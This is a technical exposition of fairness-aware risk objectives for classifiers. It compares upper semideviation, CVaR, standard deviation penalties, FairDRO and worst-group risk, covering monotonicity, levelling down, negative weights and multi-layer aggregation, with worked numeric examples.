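The limit on $\kappa$ is 2 for two equal groups and about 1.11 for a 90/10 split, and it approaches 1 as the smallest group shrinks, so 1 is the largest value that is safe for every population. In the running example, order 1 would have needed a $\kappa$ of about 1.45 to select B. That value would do no harm while the small group was worse off, but if the small group became the better-off one, its weight would be $0.1\times(1-1.45\times0.9)$, or about −0.03, and raising its risk would lower the objective.

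For higher orders, the formula with the boosts $\zeta_s$ gives a short proof. The weights there are $\pi_s(1+\zeta_s-\bar\zeta)$, and the bound on the size of the boosts also bounds their average, $\bar\zeta\le\kappa$. With $\kappa\le1$ no weight is negative, so the objective is a maximum of averages that each rise or stay put when a risk rises. The exact limit at order $q$ is $(1-\pi_{\min})^{-1/q}$, so the room above 1 disappears as the order grows. Dentcheva and Tian prove that monotonicity also survives layering, where one coherent measure combines groups within a class and another combines the classes. (FairDRO, in contrast, permits negative weights; see "Other ways to measure the spread of group risks".)

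A designer who keeps $\kappa$ at or below 1 to preserve monotonicity cannot always force group risks together. In a convex problem, a fairness constraint corresponds to a penalty with some multiplier, and a tight constraint may need a multiplier above this limit. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose instead to set a minimum rate that every group must reach, such as a lowest acceptable true positive rate. Making a group worse off can never help to satisfy a minimum, so this too avoids rewarding levelling down. It also lets the designer specify how well the worst-off group must fare, which $\kappa$ does not.

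### The standard deviation and a mistaken remark

The obvious alternative penalty is $\lambda$ times the standard deviation of the group risks. With two groups of equal size, the standard deviation is half the gap between their risks, so for risks of 0.10 and 0.20 the average risk plus the penalty is $0.15+0.05\lambda$. Raising the lower risk to 0.20 removes the penalty and makes the total 0.20, which is lower than before when $\lambda$ exceeds 1. Minimising the total would then favour making one group worse off without helping the other.

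| Objective | Risks 0.10 and 0.20 | Risks 0.20 and 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Average + 0.5 × standard deviation | **0.175** | 0.200 |
| Average + 1 × standard deviation | **0.200** | **0.200** |
| Average + 2 × standard deviation | 0.250 | **0.200** |
| Semideviation, order 1, $\kappa=1$ | **0.175** | 0.200 |
| Semideviation, order 2, $\kappa=1$ | **0.185** | 0.200 |

Unequal group sizes make matters worse. Applying the condition on $D$ to the standard deviation gives a limit on $\lambda$ of $\sqrt{\pi_{\min}/(1-\pi_{\min})}$, which shrinks towards zero with the smallest group:

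| Group shares | Limit on $\kappa$, order 1 | Limit on $\lambda$, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 90/10 | 1.11 | 0.33 |
| 85/10/5 | 1.05 | 0.23 |
| 99/1 | 1.01 | 0.10 |

Suppose one group makes up 90% of the population and has a risk of 0.20, while the other 10% has a risk of 0.10. With $\lambda=0.5$, the score is 0.205. Raising the minority's risk to 0.20 lowers the score to 0.200, so a fairly mild penalty rewards harming the minority.

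Williamson and Menon also exclude the standard deviation objective from their class, but in a remark in their 2019 preprint they say this is because it is not convex, which appears to be a mistake. The standard deviation is the length of the vector of deviations from the average, with each group's term weighted by its share. The length of a mixture of two vectors is never more than the same mixture of their lengths, so the standard deviation is convex, and it remains convex when the average is added. Rockafellar checks the axioms for this same objective and finds that only monotonicity fails. Tsang and Shehadeh (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures*, include the standard deviation among their convex measures.

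The objective satisfies all seven axioms when there are two equal groups and $0 < \lambda \le 1$. In this case it is the order-1 semideviation objective with $\kappa=2\lambda$. Tsang and Shehadeh show that for two subjects, every measure in their class is a multiple of the gap between the two. Only the multiplier then matters, and monotonicity requires it to be at most one half.

The slip may have arisen because monotonicity helps keep the training problem convex. Training minimises the score over classifiers, not over lists of risks. If each group risk is convex in the classifier's parameters, a score that is both convex and monotone makes the training problem convex too. Rockafellar warns that this can fail without monotonicity, and Almen and Dentcheva require both properties for the same purpose.

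If a classifier has one parameter $t$, and one group's risk is $0.10+0.10t^2$ while an equally large group's is always 0.20, any sensible training method should give $t=0$, which minimises the first group's risk without affecting the second's. But the average plus twice the standard deviation is $0.25-0.05t^2$ for $t$ between −1 and 1. This is concave, with minima at $t=-1$ and $t=1$, where both risks are 0.20. The order-1 semideviation objective at full strength is $0.175+0.025t^2$ on the same interval, with a single minimum at $t=0$. A monotone measure also keeps the problem convex with any convex loss in the penalty, whereas Donini and colleagues needed a linear loss for the fairness gap.

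### Does equality matter in itself?

Anyone who values equality for its own sake can challenge the argument's first premise. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1991), in *Equality or priority*, calls the view that inequality is intrinsically bad "telic egalitarianism" and raises the levelling-down objection against it. The objection is that, if this view is right, a world in which everyone is equally badly off is in one respect better than a world in which some people are better off, even though it is better for nobody. Parfit's alternative is the Priority View, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and equality has no value in itself.

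In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Larry Temkin defends egalitarianism and argues that the levelling down objection is less devastating than many have thought. He thinks the objection appeals to people because they assume that an outcome can't be worse, even in one respect, unless it is worse for someone, and he argues that this assumption has counterexamples unrelated to equality.

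Even if Temkin is right, the first premise can stand, because it concerns the total score. A moderate egalitarian can hold that levelling down is better for equality but worse overall. The semideviation objective treats levelling down the same way. When risks of 0.10 and 0.20 become 0.20 and 0.20, the order-1 penalty at full strength falls by 0.025 but the average rises by 0.05, so the total gets worse. Parfit (2012) denies that such a balance rescues the moral theory, since a theory should also be right about which facts make an outcome better or worse. That is a fair point about theories, but a designer choosing a classifier needs only the ranking of outcomes.

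Tsang and Shehadeh also treat inequality separately from efficiency. Their axioms cover only the inequality measure and do not include monotonicity. A measure that is zero only at perfect equality cannot satisfy monotonicity, because it has to fall when levelling down removes a gap. They add the measure to an efficiency objective with any positive multiplier, so protection against levelling down depends entirely on the multiplier the user picks.

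That leaves the strict egalitarian, who would sometimes accept levelling down, all things considered. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that the possible justifications for levelling down can rarely succeed in practice. They add that researchers in fair machine learning do not do the measurement, reporting or analysis that such a justification would need.

### The view from behind a veil of ignorance

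Welfare economics gives a more positive reason for scoring the average and the spread together. In *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues (2018) ask which model people would choose if they knew it would be applied to them but didn't know which of its subjects they would be. A risk-averse person in that position would dislike both a low average benefit and a wide spread. The paper's measure is therefore the average of $b^\alpha$ over individuals, where $b$ is a person's benefit and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1.

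In their example, one model gives five people a benefit of 0.80 each, and another gives them 0.78, 0.90, 0.92, 1.10 and 1.30. A measure of inequality ranks the first model higher, but four of the five people are better off under the second and the fifth loses only 0.02. The welfare measure ranks the second model higher. Monotonicity does not apply here, because one person loses, but the semideviation approach also ranks the second model higher at low orders. For benefits rather than losses, it subtracts the average shortfall from the mean, which gives the second model a score of 1.00 − 0.08 = 0.92 at order 1 and full strength, and 0.89 at order 2. From about order 17 upwards, the first model ranks higher. As the order grows without limit, the score approaches the benefit of the worst-off person, which is 0.80 in the first model and 0.78 in the second.

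The two approaches also differ in principle, because Heidari and colleagues adopt an axiom that the semideviation objective violates. It requires that anyone who fares the same under two models should have no influence on which model ranks higher. Take three equal groups and two classifiers. The first has risks of 0.20 and 0.20 for groups 1 and 2, the second has 0.10 and 0.29, and group 3's risk is the same under both. The order-1 objective at full strength depends on what that risk is:

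| Risk of group 3 | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | **0.200** | 0.229 |
| 0.60 | 0.422 | **0.420** |

When group 3 has a risk of 0.60, it raises the average above the risks of both other groups, so the gap between groups 1 and 2 no longer adds to the penalty and the classifier with the lower average risk scores better. A supporter of the Priority View would object, since on that view the importance of helping a group depends on how badly off it is, not on how other groups are doing. The semideviation objective compares each group with the average, which puts it nearer to moderate egalitarianism. The welfare argument therefore supports the objective's general form but does not show that it is better than others of that form.

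### Losses, errors and benefits

The guarantee covers only the quantities in the objective, which in practice are surrogate losses on the training data. These losses only approximate the number of errors, and can fall when that number rises. For example, if the scores of two positive cases change from 0.2 each to 1.5 and −0.4, their average hinge loss falls from 0.8 to 0.7, but the classifier now gets one of them wrong. If the group's other scores stay the same, the new classifier counts as no worse for the group under the monotonicity axiom, even though it makes one more error. If no other group's error rate falls, the change is levelling down, or something worse, when measured by errors, which are what people care about.

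Williamson and Menon acknowledge a version of this problem in their experiments, where the method directly encourages similar group risks only for the square-hinge loss used in training. A designer can guard against it by comparing each group's error rate on fresh data with the same group's error rate under an unpenalised classifier. The designer could not tell from the gap between groups alone whether it had narrowed by levelling down.

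Errors also differ from harms. Heidari and colleagues define benefit separately from loss. In their ordering, a deserving applicant who is refused has the lowest benefit and an undeserving one who is approved has the highest. In the loan table in the first section, group A includes 15 approved applicants who would default. Refusing them would cut the group's error rate from 20% to 5% and, by this measure, make 15 people worse off. It is debatable whether a loan that someone cannot repay benefits them, but an objective built on error rates counts the refusals as an improvement either way. For yes-or-no decisions, Heidari and colleagues prove that a function linear in the prediction can represent any assignment of benefits to the four possible outcomes, which keeps their fairness constraint convex. The designer can therefore apply monotonicity directly to benefits, provided someone is willing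 to specify them.

### Which group is worse off

Law invariance is the most contestable axiom. Williamson and Menon call it clearly desirable that the identity of the groups should not matter. Tsang and Shehadeh adopt a similar condition, as do Heidari and colleagues. But Mittelstadt and colleagues describe the field's presumptive aim as improving outcomes for historically disadvantaged groups. With two groups of equal size, a law-invariant measure gives the same score whether the higher-risk group has a long history of exclusion or none.

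The designer can partly address this by giving a disadvantaged group a weight above its population share, and the objective remains monotone for $\kappa$ up to 1 whatever the weights. At order 1, however, the penalty itself still treats gaps in either direction the same way.

A designer who wants more than this can drop law invariance and keep monotonicity. If group 1 is the disadvantaged group, one such objective is

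$$\mu+\kappa\,\pi_1\max(0,\;R_1-\mu),$$

which penalises only that group's excess over the average. When group 1 is above the average, every other group has the weight $\pi_s(1-\kappa\pi_1)$, which is positive for $\kappa$ up to 1. The objective satisfies all five axioms of coherence, so levelling down cannot lower it. It gives up aversity along with law invariance, because a gap in group 1's favour then costs nothing.

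## Other ways to measure the spread of group risks

Conditional value at risk, the standard deviation and worst-group risk are three well-known alternatives to the upper semideviation. Although their formulas look unrelated, we can compare these measures by imagining an adversary who reweights the groups after seeing the classifier's risk on each one. The measures differ in which weightings the adversary may choose.

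Apart from some technical conditions, every score that is convex and positively homogeneous can be written in this form:

$$\text{score}(R)=\max_{w\in W}\ \sum_s w_s R_s .$$

The adversary picks the weights $w$ from the permitted set $W$ that make the sum as large as possible, and the classifier is trained to minimise this maximum. The choice of $W$ determines many properties of the score. If the weights always sum to 1, adding a constant to every risk adds the same constant to the score. As Royset explains, the score is monotone exactly when $W$ contains no negative weights.

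If a set has no negative weights, one can also read it as the range of future populations that the score guards against, as with the semideviation. Negative weights rule out this reading because no group can make up −20% of a population.

For the upper semideviation of order $q$, the permitted weights are

$$w_s=\pi_s(1+\zeta_s-\bar\zeta),\qquad \zeta_s\ge 0,\qquad \Bigl(\sum_s\pi_s\zeta_s^{\,q'}\Bigr)^{1/q'}\le\kappa,\qquad \frac1q+\frac1{q'}=1 .$$

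This extends the formula with boosts in "The penalty on above-average group risk" to every order. $q'$ is 2 at order 2 and grows without limit as the order falls towards 1.

With two groups, the set is an interval, because one group's weight determines the other's. The two ends of the interval fully determine the measure. For a 90/10 split and the order-1 penalty at full strength, they are the small group's two effective weights from the earlier section, 1% if the group is better off and 19% if it is worse off. The small group is worse off under both classifiers A and B from the running example, so only the upper end affects the choice between them. B is preferred if that end is above 3/13, or about 23%.

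### Conditional value at risk

Applied to group risks, conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages over the worst-off share $\beta$ of the total group weight:

$$\text{CVaR}_\beta=\min_{\eta}\ \Bigl\{\eta+\frac1\beta\sum_s\pi_s\max(0,\;R_s-\eta)\Bigr\}.$$

The auxiliary threshold $\eta$ marks the edge of the worst part. Raising $\eta$ slightly increases the first term by the same amount and reduces the second by that amount times the total weight of the groups above $\eta$, divided by $\beta$. The two effects balance when that weight equals $\beta$. If the edge falls inside a group, only part of that group is included in the worst part. For classifier A and $\beta=0.25$, the small group makes up 10 percentage points of the worst 25%, and the large group makes up the other 15. The threshold is the large group's risk, 0.10, and the CVaR is 0.10 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.18.

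The adversary can choose any group weights that sum to 1, with each weight between 0 and $\pi_s/\beta$. At $\beta=1$ the caps equal the original weights, so the adversary must use those weights and the score is the average risk. When $\beta$ is at most the smallest group's share, the adversary can put all the weight on any one group, and the score is the worst-group risk.

Laguel, Pillutla and colleagues (2022), in *Superquantiles at Work*, describe a use of this set in federated learning, where many phones train one model without pooling their data. Each phone is a group. A new phone's data may resemble a mixture of the training phones' data in unusual proportions. Minimising CVaR with $\beta=0.5$ gives the lowest worst-case risk over all mixtures in which no training phone has more than twice its usual share.

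The order-1 semideviation at full strength also limits every group to less than double its weight, but it distributes the weight differently. In the earlier example, four groups of equal size have risks of 0.35, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.10. CVaR at $\beta=0.5$ gives the two worst-off groups 50% each and the other two nothing, while the order-1 semideviation gives the first two 37.5% each and the other two 12.5% each.

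This difference comes from the threshold. The semideviation measures excesses from the mean, which depends on every group's risk. CVaR measures them from a quantile, so changes in the risk of groups below the quantile don't affect the score unless those groups cross it. Suppose training doubles the risk of the two better-off groups to 0.20 and leaves the other two unchanged. CVaR stays at 0.30, but the semideviation objective rises from 0.250 to 0.275. Because CVaR is monotone, levelling down never lowers it, but in this example levelling down doesn't raise it either. The semideviation objective gives every group a positive weight for any $\kappa$ up to 1 and any finite order.

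A mixture of CVaR and the average repairs this. Dentcheva and Tian offer it as a second way to combine risks:

$$(1-\kappa)\,\mu+\kappa\,\text{CVaR}_\beta .$$

Every group then keeps at least $1-\kappa$ times its original weight. The order-1 semideviation objective is a mixture of this kind whose settings depend on the classifier. If the groups above the average make up a share $P$ of the population, the objective equals $(1-\kappa P)\mu+\kappa P\,\text{CVaR}_P$. For A at full strength, that is 0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.138, as before. With CVaR, the designer fixes the size of the worst part in advance, whereas the semideviation uses whatever share of the population is above the average.

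The notation for CVaR is easy to misread because papers define $\alpha$ differently. In Williamson and Menon's notation, the worst part has size $1-\alpha$, while in Dentcheva and Tian's it has size $\alpha$. An $\alpha$ of 0.9 means the worst 10% under the first definition and the worst 90% under the second, which gives 0.300 and 0.122 for classifier A. For $n$ groups of equal weight, Williamson and Menon print a formula that averages the worst $n\alpha$ groups, although their definition implies $n(1-\alpha)$. Dentcheva and Tian's 2026 paper calls the threshold the $\alpha$-quantile, although its formula makes it the $(1-\alpha)$-quantile. Using $\beta$ for the size of the worst part avoids the confusion.

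The version that Williamson and Menon propose for a finite sample also weights all groups equally. With two groups, each starts with a weight of a half, so the worse-off group can receive all the weight when $\beta$ is 0.5 or less. Their experiments compare men and women at nine settings of $\alpha$, from 0.1 to 0.9. As the objective is written, the five settings from 0.5 upwards all minimise the worst-group risk. Only the four lower settings give a compromise between average risk and worst-group risk, with weights for the worse-off group of about 56% to 83%.

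### The standard deviation and FairDRO

The set for the average plus $\lambda$ times the standard deviation is closely related to the one for the order-2 semideviation. Drop the requirement that the boosts $\zeta_s$ be non-negative, and the order-2 set with $\kappa=\lambda$ turns into the standard deviation's. Without that requirement, the adversary can take more from a better-off group than its whole weight. The set can also be written as a ball around the original weights:

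$$\sum_s w_s=1,\qquad \sum_s\frac{(w_s-\pi_s)^2}{\pi_s}\le\lambda^2 .$$

The sum of squares is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far one set of weights is from another.

*Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2023) builds a training method called FairDRO on this ball. DRO stands for distributionally robust optimisation, the general name for training against an adversary who chooses the weights. The goal is for each group to have the same accuracy within each class, which is equalised odds when there are two classes. The paper's measure of unfairness is the largest accuracy gap between any two groups within each class, averaged over the classes.

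FairDRO accordingly gives the adversary a separate choice of weights for each class. Write $R_s^y$ for the average loss of group $s$ on cases of class $y$, $K$ for the number of classes and $m$ for the number of groups. The objective is

$$\min_f\ \frac1K\sum_y\ \max_{w\in W_\rho}\ \sum_s w_s R_s^y,\qquad W_\rho=\Bigl\{w:\ \sum_s w_s=1,\ \ m\sum_s\bigl(w_s-\tfrac1m\bigr)^2\le\rho\Bigr\}.$$

All groups start with an equal weight of $1/m$, and $\rho$ sets the size of the ball. (In the previous section, $\rho$ stood for the score.)

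The adversary's problem has an exact solution. Let $\bar R^y$ be the plain average of the group risks in class $y$ and $\sigma^y$ their standard deviation. Shifting the weights away from $1/m$ changes the sum by the shifts times the groups' deviations from the average. For shifts of a given total length, this is greatest when they are proportional to the deviations. The best weights and the resulting score are therefore

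$$w_s^*=\frac1m\Bigl(1+\sqrt\rho\;\frac{R_s^y-\bar R^y}{\sigma^y}\Bigr),\qquad \sum_s w_s^*R_s^y=\bar R^y+\sqrt\rho\;\sigma^y .$$

For each class, FairDRO adds the average group risk to $\sqrt\rho$ times the standard deviation of the group risks, and it minimises the average of this sum over the classes. Jung and colleagues take the identity behind this objective from Xie and colleagues, who applied it to differences between domains.

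Treating the classes separately captures gaps between groups even when their overall error rates are equal. In the loan table in the first section, the two groups' error rates within each class are 10% and 30%, with an average of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10, so FairDRO's objective is $0.20+0.10\sqrt\rho$.

Jung and colleagues describe the objective as ordinary training with their measure of unfairness as an exact penalty. That holds for two groups, where the standard deviation is half the gap. With more groups, this ratio varies, so the two penalties can rank classifiers differently. For example, risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have the same gap as risks of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, but their standard deviations are 0.082 and 0.094. The paper also inverts the conversion factor. It gives a multiplier on the gap between $\sqrt2\,\sqrt\rho$ and $\sqrt2\,m\sqrt\rho$, but its own inequalities imply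 a range from $\sqrt\rho/(\sqrt2\,m)$ to $\sqrt\rho/\sqrt2$. For two groups, the correct value is $\sqrt\rho/2$.

#### The alternating algorithm

FairDRO trains by alternating between the classifier and the weights:

1. Start with equal weights for all groups in every class.
2. Train the classifier for one pass through the data on the weighted losses, drawing equally from every combination of class and group.
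3. Compute each group's error rate in each class over the whole training set, and put these rates into the formula for $w^*$.
4. Move the current weights part of the way towards $w^*$, and return to step 2.

In step 2 the loss is cross-entropy, the usual surrogate for neural networks, while step 3 uses the 0-1 loss. The weights therefore respond to actual mistakes, even though the classifier trains on a smooth stand-in. This deals with part of the mismatch between surrogate losses and errors that the previous section described. (When they fine-tune a pre-trained language model, which takes only a few passes, Jung and colleagues update the weights every 100 steps.)

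The fraction in step 4 is $1-t/T$ after pass $t$ of $T$, so early updates nearly replace the weights and late ones hardly change them. Jung and colleagues introduced this schedule because the weights otherwise oscillated. With two groups, this happens because each group's deviation from the average is exactly one standard deviation, however small the gap, so $w^*$ is always $(1+\sqrt\rho)/2$ for the worse-off group and $(1-\sqrt\rho)/2$ for the other. If a small change during training reverses which group is worse off, their target weights swap.

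#### Negative weights

By the same formula, the better-off of two groups has a negative target weight when $\rho$ exceeds 1. With $m$ groups, a target weight can be negative once $\rho$ exceeds $1/(m-1)$. This lowest threshold applies when one group does better than all the others and the others are equal. Jung and colleagues searched values of $\rho$ from 0.01 to 100. At 100, two groups would have target weights of 5.5 and −4.5.

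They present negative weights as a strength, because these penalise a high-accuracy group more aggressively than ordinary reweighting can. But when a group's weight is negative, more errors on that group improve the objective. If we apply the formula to the running example as if there were only one class, then at $\rho=4$ the worse-off group has a weight of 1.5 and the other −0.5, which gives scores of 0.400 for A, 0.235 for B and 0.200 for C. The objective therefore selects C over B, which rewards levelling down. The selection switches from B to C at exactly $\rho=1$.

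Negative weights also weaken the case for the surrogate loss. Suitably scaled cross-entropy is an upper bound on the number of errors, so a weighted sum of cross-entropies bounds the weighted sum of errors, but only if no weight is negative. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this condition. Multiplying a convex loss by a negative number also makes it concave. Because cross-entropy has no upper limit, the classifier could keep lowering the objective by getting worse on the better-off group while the weights are held fixed. In practice, preventing this depends on the next update of the weights.

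Requiring non-negative weights makes the measure monotone. Jung and colleagues tested that variant too (see "Accuracy cost compared with fairness constraints"). With two groups, this variant equals the worst-group risk for all $\rho \ge 1$. A designer who wants to bring two groups' risks closer together than minimising the worst-group risk does must give up monotonicity, with this measure or any other whose weights sum to 1.

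Another repair is to measure the distance between weightings by relative entropy, which is defined only for non-negative weights. Royset calls the result entropic value at risk. The adversary may choose any weights with

$$\sum_s w_s\ln\frac{w_s}{\pi_s}\le\ln\frac1\beta .$$

This score is at least as high as CVaR at the same $\beta$. For the 90/10 split and $\beta=0.5$, the small group's weight can reach 58%, compared with 20% under CVaR. Williamson and Menon list it as one of the measures worth studying for fairness.

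### Worst-group risk

For worst-group risk, the adversary can choose any non-negative group weights that sum to 1. It puts all the weight on the group with the highest risk, so the score is that group's risk. Williamson and Menon connect this with the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle, which judges an arrangement by how the worst-off fare.

Scoring a classifier by its worst-group risk gives the strongest protection against a change in the population. If each group's risk stays the same, the average risk cannot exceed the worst-group risk, however the mix of existing groups changes. The designer also doesn't need to know the groups' shares, because the score doesn't depend on them.

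The name group DRO comes from Sagawa and colleagues (2020), who treated each combination of class and group as a separate group. Jung and colleagues compared this method with training that weights all those combinations equally. On CivilComments, a set of online comments to be classified as toxic or not, group DRO raised the accuracy on the worst combination from 61.3% to 69.7% and average accuracy from 78.1% to 80.3%. The average accuracy gap between groups hardly changed, going from 12.2 to 12.6 percentage points. On COMPAS, the reoffending data, the worst accuracy rose from 50.8% to 57.6% and the gap fell from 14.5 to 6.7 points. Raising the lowest accuracy and closing gaps are therefore different goals, and a method can achieve the first without the second.

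The measure depends only on the risk of the worst-off group, which is why B and C tie. If that group's risk cannot fall any further, perhaps because its data are noisy, lowering the other groups' risks does not improve the objective.

The worst-group risk is also the measure most sensitive to sampling noise. With 20 groups of 100 people, each with a true error rate of 20%, the highest measured rate will be about 27% on average. Training then focuses on whichever group has the highest measured rate by chance. The same noise raises the order-1 semideviation objective at full strength by only about 1.6 points, to 21.6%, because it averages the excesses over all the groups. Splitting the population into more and smaller groups makes the problem worse for both measures, but more so for the worst-group risk.

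### Methods without group labels

Some sensitive attributes don't divide people into a few groups. Williamson and Menon give income as an example. If no two people in the sample have the same income, each person is a separate group whose risk is that person's own loss $\ell_i$. CVaR across groups then becomes CVaR across the $N$ individuals:

$$\min_{\eta}\ \Bigl\{\eta+\frac1{\beta N}\sum_{i=1}^N\max(0,\;\ell_i-\eta)\Bigr\}.$$

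The formula no longer includes the attribute, so it can be used where law or company policy rules out group data. The designer chooses only the size of the worst-served part of the population. Fan and colleagues proposed the same objective in 2017 to make classifiers more robust, rather than fairer. Hashimoto and colleagues, whose simulation of departing users appears in the first section, also train against an adversary that reweights individuals, but they limit the reweighting with a chi-squared ball.

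The CVaR of the individual losses is attractive because it gives a guarantee for groups nobody has identified. The adversary may multiply any person's weight by up to $1/\beta$. Putting all the weight on a group that makes up a share $\pi_s$ of the population multiplies its members' weights by $1/\pi_s$, which is within the limit if $\pi_s \geq \beta$. So the risk of every group of at least that size is at most the CVaR.

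The guarantee can be very loose. Under the 0-1 loss, the worst fraction $\beta$ of the population consists of misclassified people, plus correctly classified ones if there are too few misclassified people to fill it. The CVaR is therefore the error rate divided by $\beta$, or 1 if the error rate exceeds $\beta$. It depends only on the overall error rate, not on how mistakes are distributed across groups. For classifier A and $\beta=0.1$, it guarantees only that the small group's error rate is at most 100%, when it is actually 30%. A method of this kind can help a disadvantaged group only if the loss grades mistakes by size and that group's losses tend to be among the largest.

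Laguel and colleagues illustrate the difference that labels make with an invented regression problem. Four users, with 80% of the data, follow one pattern, and a fifth user follows another. The table shows the average absolute error of three fitted models:

| What training minimises | Four similar users | Fifth user | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 4.59 | 17.76 | 13.17 |
| CVaR over individual data points, worst 10% | 9.88 | 13.62 | 3.74 |
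| CVaR over users, worst 20% | 10.87 | 11.46 | 0.59 |

CVaR over data points removes most of the gap without using user labels. CVaR over users removes nearly all of it. With five equally weighted users, the worst 20% is a single user, so this version minimises the worst user's loss. Both versions more than double the majority's average error. The example suits the method because the minority's data points are exactly the ones that the ordinary model fits badly.

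In real data, a large loss can also come from a wrong label. If 5% of the labels are wrong and the classifier has large losses on those cases, they make up half of the worst 10%, and training concentrates on fitting the wrong labels. Laguel and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming someone has already removed the outliers. Averaging losses within known groups reduces the influence of these errors, but doesn't eliminate it if one group's labels are less accurate than another's.

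### The measures compared

The final table gives the three classifiers' scores under each measure. The group weights are 90% and 10% except in the FairDRO row, which uses equal weights and treats all the cases as one class. The third column gives the small group's weight when that group is better off than the large group and when it is worse off. Bold marks the lowest score. For CVaR over individuals, the risks are error rates.

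CVaR at $\beta=0.25$ and the standard deviation at $\lambda=1$ give the same scores for all three classifiers. But when the small group is better off, CVaR gives it no weight, while the standard deviation rewards making it worse off. The order-2 semideviation at full strength gives the small group almost as much weight as the other two do when it is worse off, and still gives it a little when it is better off.

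| Measure | Setting | Small group's weight: better off / worse off | A | B | C | Monotone at this setting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | none | 10% / 10% | **0.120** | 0.137 | 0.200 | Yes |
| Semideviation, order 1 | $\kappa=1$ | 1% / 19% | **0.138** | 0.143 | 0.200 | Yes |
| Semideviation, order 2 | $\kappa=1$ | 0.5% / 38.5% | 0.177 | **0.157** | 0.200 | Yes |
| CVaR across groups | $\beta=0.5$ | 0% / 20% | **0.140** | 0.144 | 0.200 | Yes |
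| CVaR across groups | $\beta=0.25$ | 0% / 40% | 0.180 | **0.158** | 0.200 | Yes |
| Entropic value at risk | $\beta=0.5$ | 0% / 58% | 0.216 | **0.170** | 0.200 | Yes |
| Standard deviation | $\lambda=1/3$ | 0% / 20% | **0.140** | 0.144 | 0.200 | Yes, but not above 1/3 |
| Standard deviation | $\lambda=1$ | −20% / 40% | 0.180 | **0.158** | 0.200 | No |
| FairDRO's formula | $\rho=4$ | −50% / 150% | 0.400 | 0.235 | **0.200** | No |
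| Worst-group risk | none | 0% / 100% | 0.300 | **0.200** | **0.200** | Yes |
| CVaR over individuals | $\beta=0.5$ | not applicable | **0.240** | 0.274 | 0.400 | Yes |

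## Building and minimising the objective with several classes and groups

A semideviation across whole groups misses gaps like the one in the first section's loan table, where the groups have equal error rates overall but not within each class. Dentcheva and Tian capture such gaps by applying risk measures first to the people in each combination of class and group, then across the groups in each class, and finally across the classes. They call the resulting classifier CNACR, short for classification with nonlinear aggregation of contextual risks.

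### The three layers

Write + for applicants who would repay and − for those who would default, and call each combination of a class and a group a cell. Two classes and two groups make four cells. The inner layer reduces the losses of the people in a cell to one number. If it is an order-1 semideviation, the risk of the cell for class $c$ and group $s$ is

$$V_{c,s}=\bar\ell_{c,s}+\kappa_{\text{in}}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\;\ell-\bar\ell_{c,s})\mid c,s\bigr],$$

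where $\bar\ell_{c,s}$ is the cell's average loss. The middle layer combines the two groups in each class, and the outer layer combines the classes:

$$W_c=p_{c,1}V_{c,1}+p_{c,2}V_{c,2}+\kappa_{\text{mid}}\,p_{c,1}p_{c,2}\,|V_{c,1}-V_{c,2}|,$$

$$\text{objective}=\pi_+W_++\pi_-W_-+\kappa_{\text{out}}\,\pi_+\pi_-\,|W_+-W_-|.$$

Here $p_{c,s}$ is group $s$'s share of class $c$, and $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ are now the classes' shares of the data. The 2025 version averages the classes, which is equivalent to setting $\kappa_{\text{out}}=0$. The 2026 version adds the second penalty. With more than two groups or classes, the semideviation $D_q$ replaces the weighted gap.

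In the loan table, under the 0-1 loss and with $\kappa_{\text{in}}=0$, the cell risks are 0.10 and 0.30 among applicants who would repay and 0.30 and 0.10 among those who would not. With $\kappa_{\text{mid}}=1$, each class has a risk of 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.25. Because these risks are equal, the outer layer adds nothing and the objective is 0.25. A semideviation across whole groups would give an objective of 0.20, the same as for a classifier with no gap in either class.

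The inner layer protects individuals with unusually large losses. In the first section's example, two positive cases with scores of 0.2 each had the same average hinge loss as two with scores of 1.5 and −0.6. The inner penalty is zero for the first pair and $0.4\kappa_{\text{in}}$ for the second, which includes a misclassified case. But a wrong label also produces a large loss, so a strong inner penalty can make the classifier fit mislabelled examples. In Dentcheva and Tian's 2025 tests on handwritten digits with a tenth of the training labels wrong, a small inner penalty did better than either a large one or almost none.

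In the + class, the middle layer targets equal opportunity by comparing the groups' risks on truly positive cases. Under the 0-1 loss and without an inner penalty, its penalty is zero exactly when equal opportunity holds. Adding an inner semideviation doesn't change this, because it turns an error rate $e$ into $e+\kappa_{\text{in}}e(1-e)$, which still rises with $e$. With the hinge loss used in training, the match is only approximate. CNACR also penalises the gap in the − class, so with two classes it aims at equalised odds. A designer who cares only about equal opportunity can set $\kappa_{\text{mid}}$ to zero for the − class.

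With three or more classes, one number per cell is not enough to establish fairness. Dentcheva and Tian define a fair classifier here as one whose whole distribution of predictions, given the true class, is the same for every group. Suppose a hospital sorts patients into urgent, soon and routine, and misclassifies 10% of the urgent patients in each of two groups. If it sends one group's misclassified patients to "soon" and the other's to "routine", it treats the groups differently even though their error rates are equal. The middle layer cannot detect this difference under the 0-1 loss, and the hinge loss reflects it only indirectly. Dentcheva and Tian propose checking for it after training with a chi-square test, a standard test of whether counts across categories follow the same distribution in every group.

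The outer layer prevents the classifier from neglecting a whole class. It can also strengthen or weaken the protection of a group, because effective weights multiply from layer to layer. Suppose 30% of applicants would repay (the + class) and a minority makes up 10% of them, so its cell holds 3% of the data. If the minority is the worse-off group in that class, $\kappa_{\text{mid}}=1$ raises its share of the class's weight to 19%. If the + class has the higher risk, $\kappa_{\text{out}}=0.5$ raises the class's weight from 30% to 40.5%, and the cell gets 7.7% of the total. If the + class has the lower risk, its weight drops to 19.5% and the cell gets only 3.7%, so the outer semideviation undoes most of the minority's gain from the middle one.

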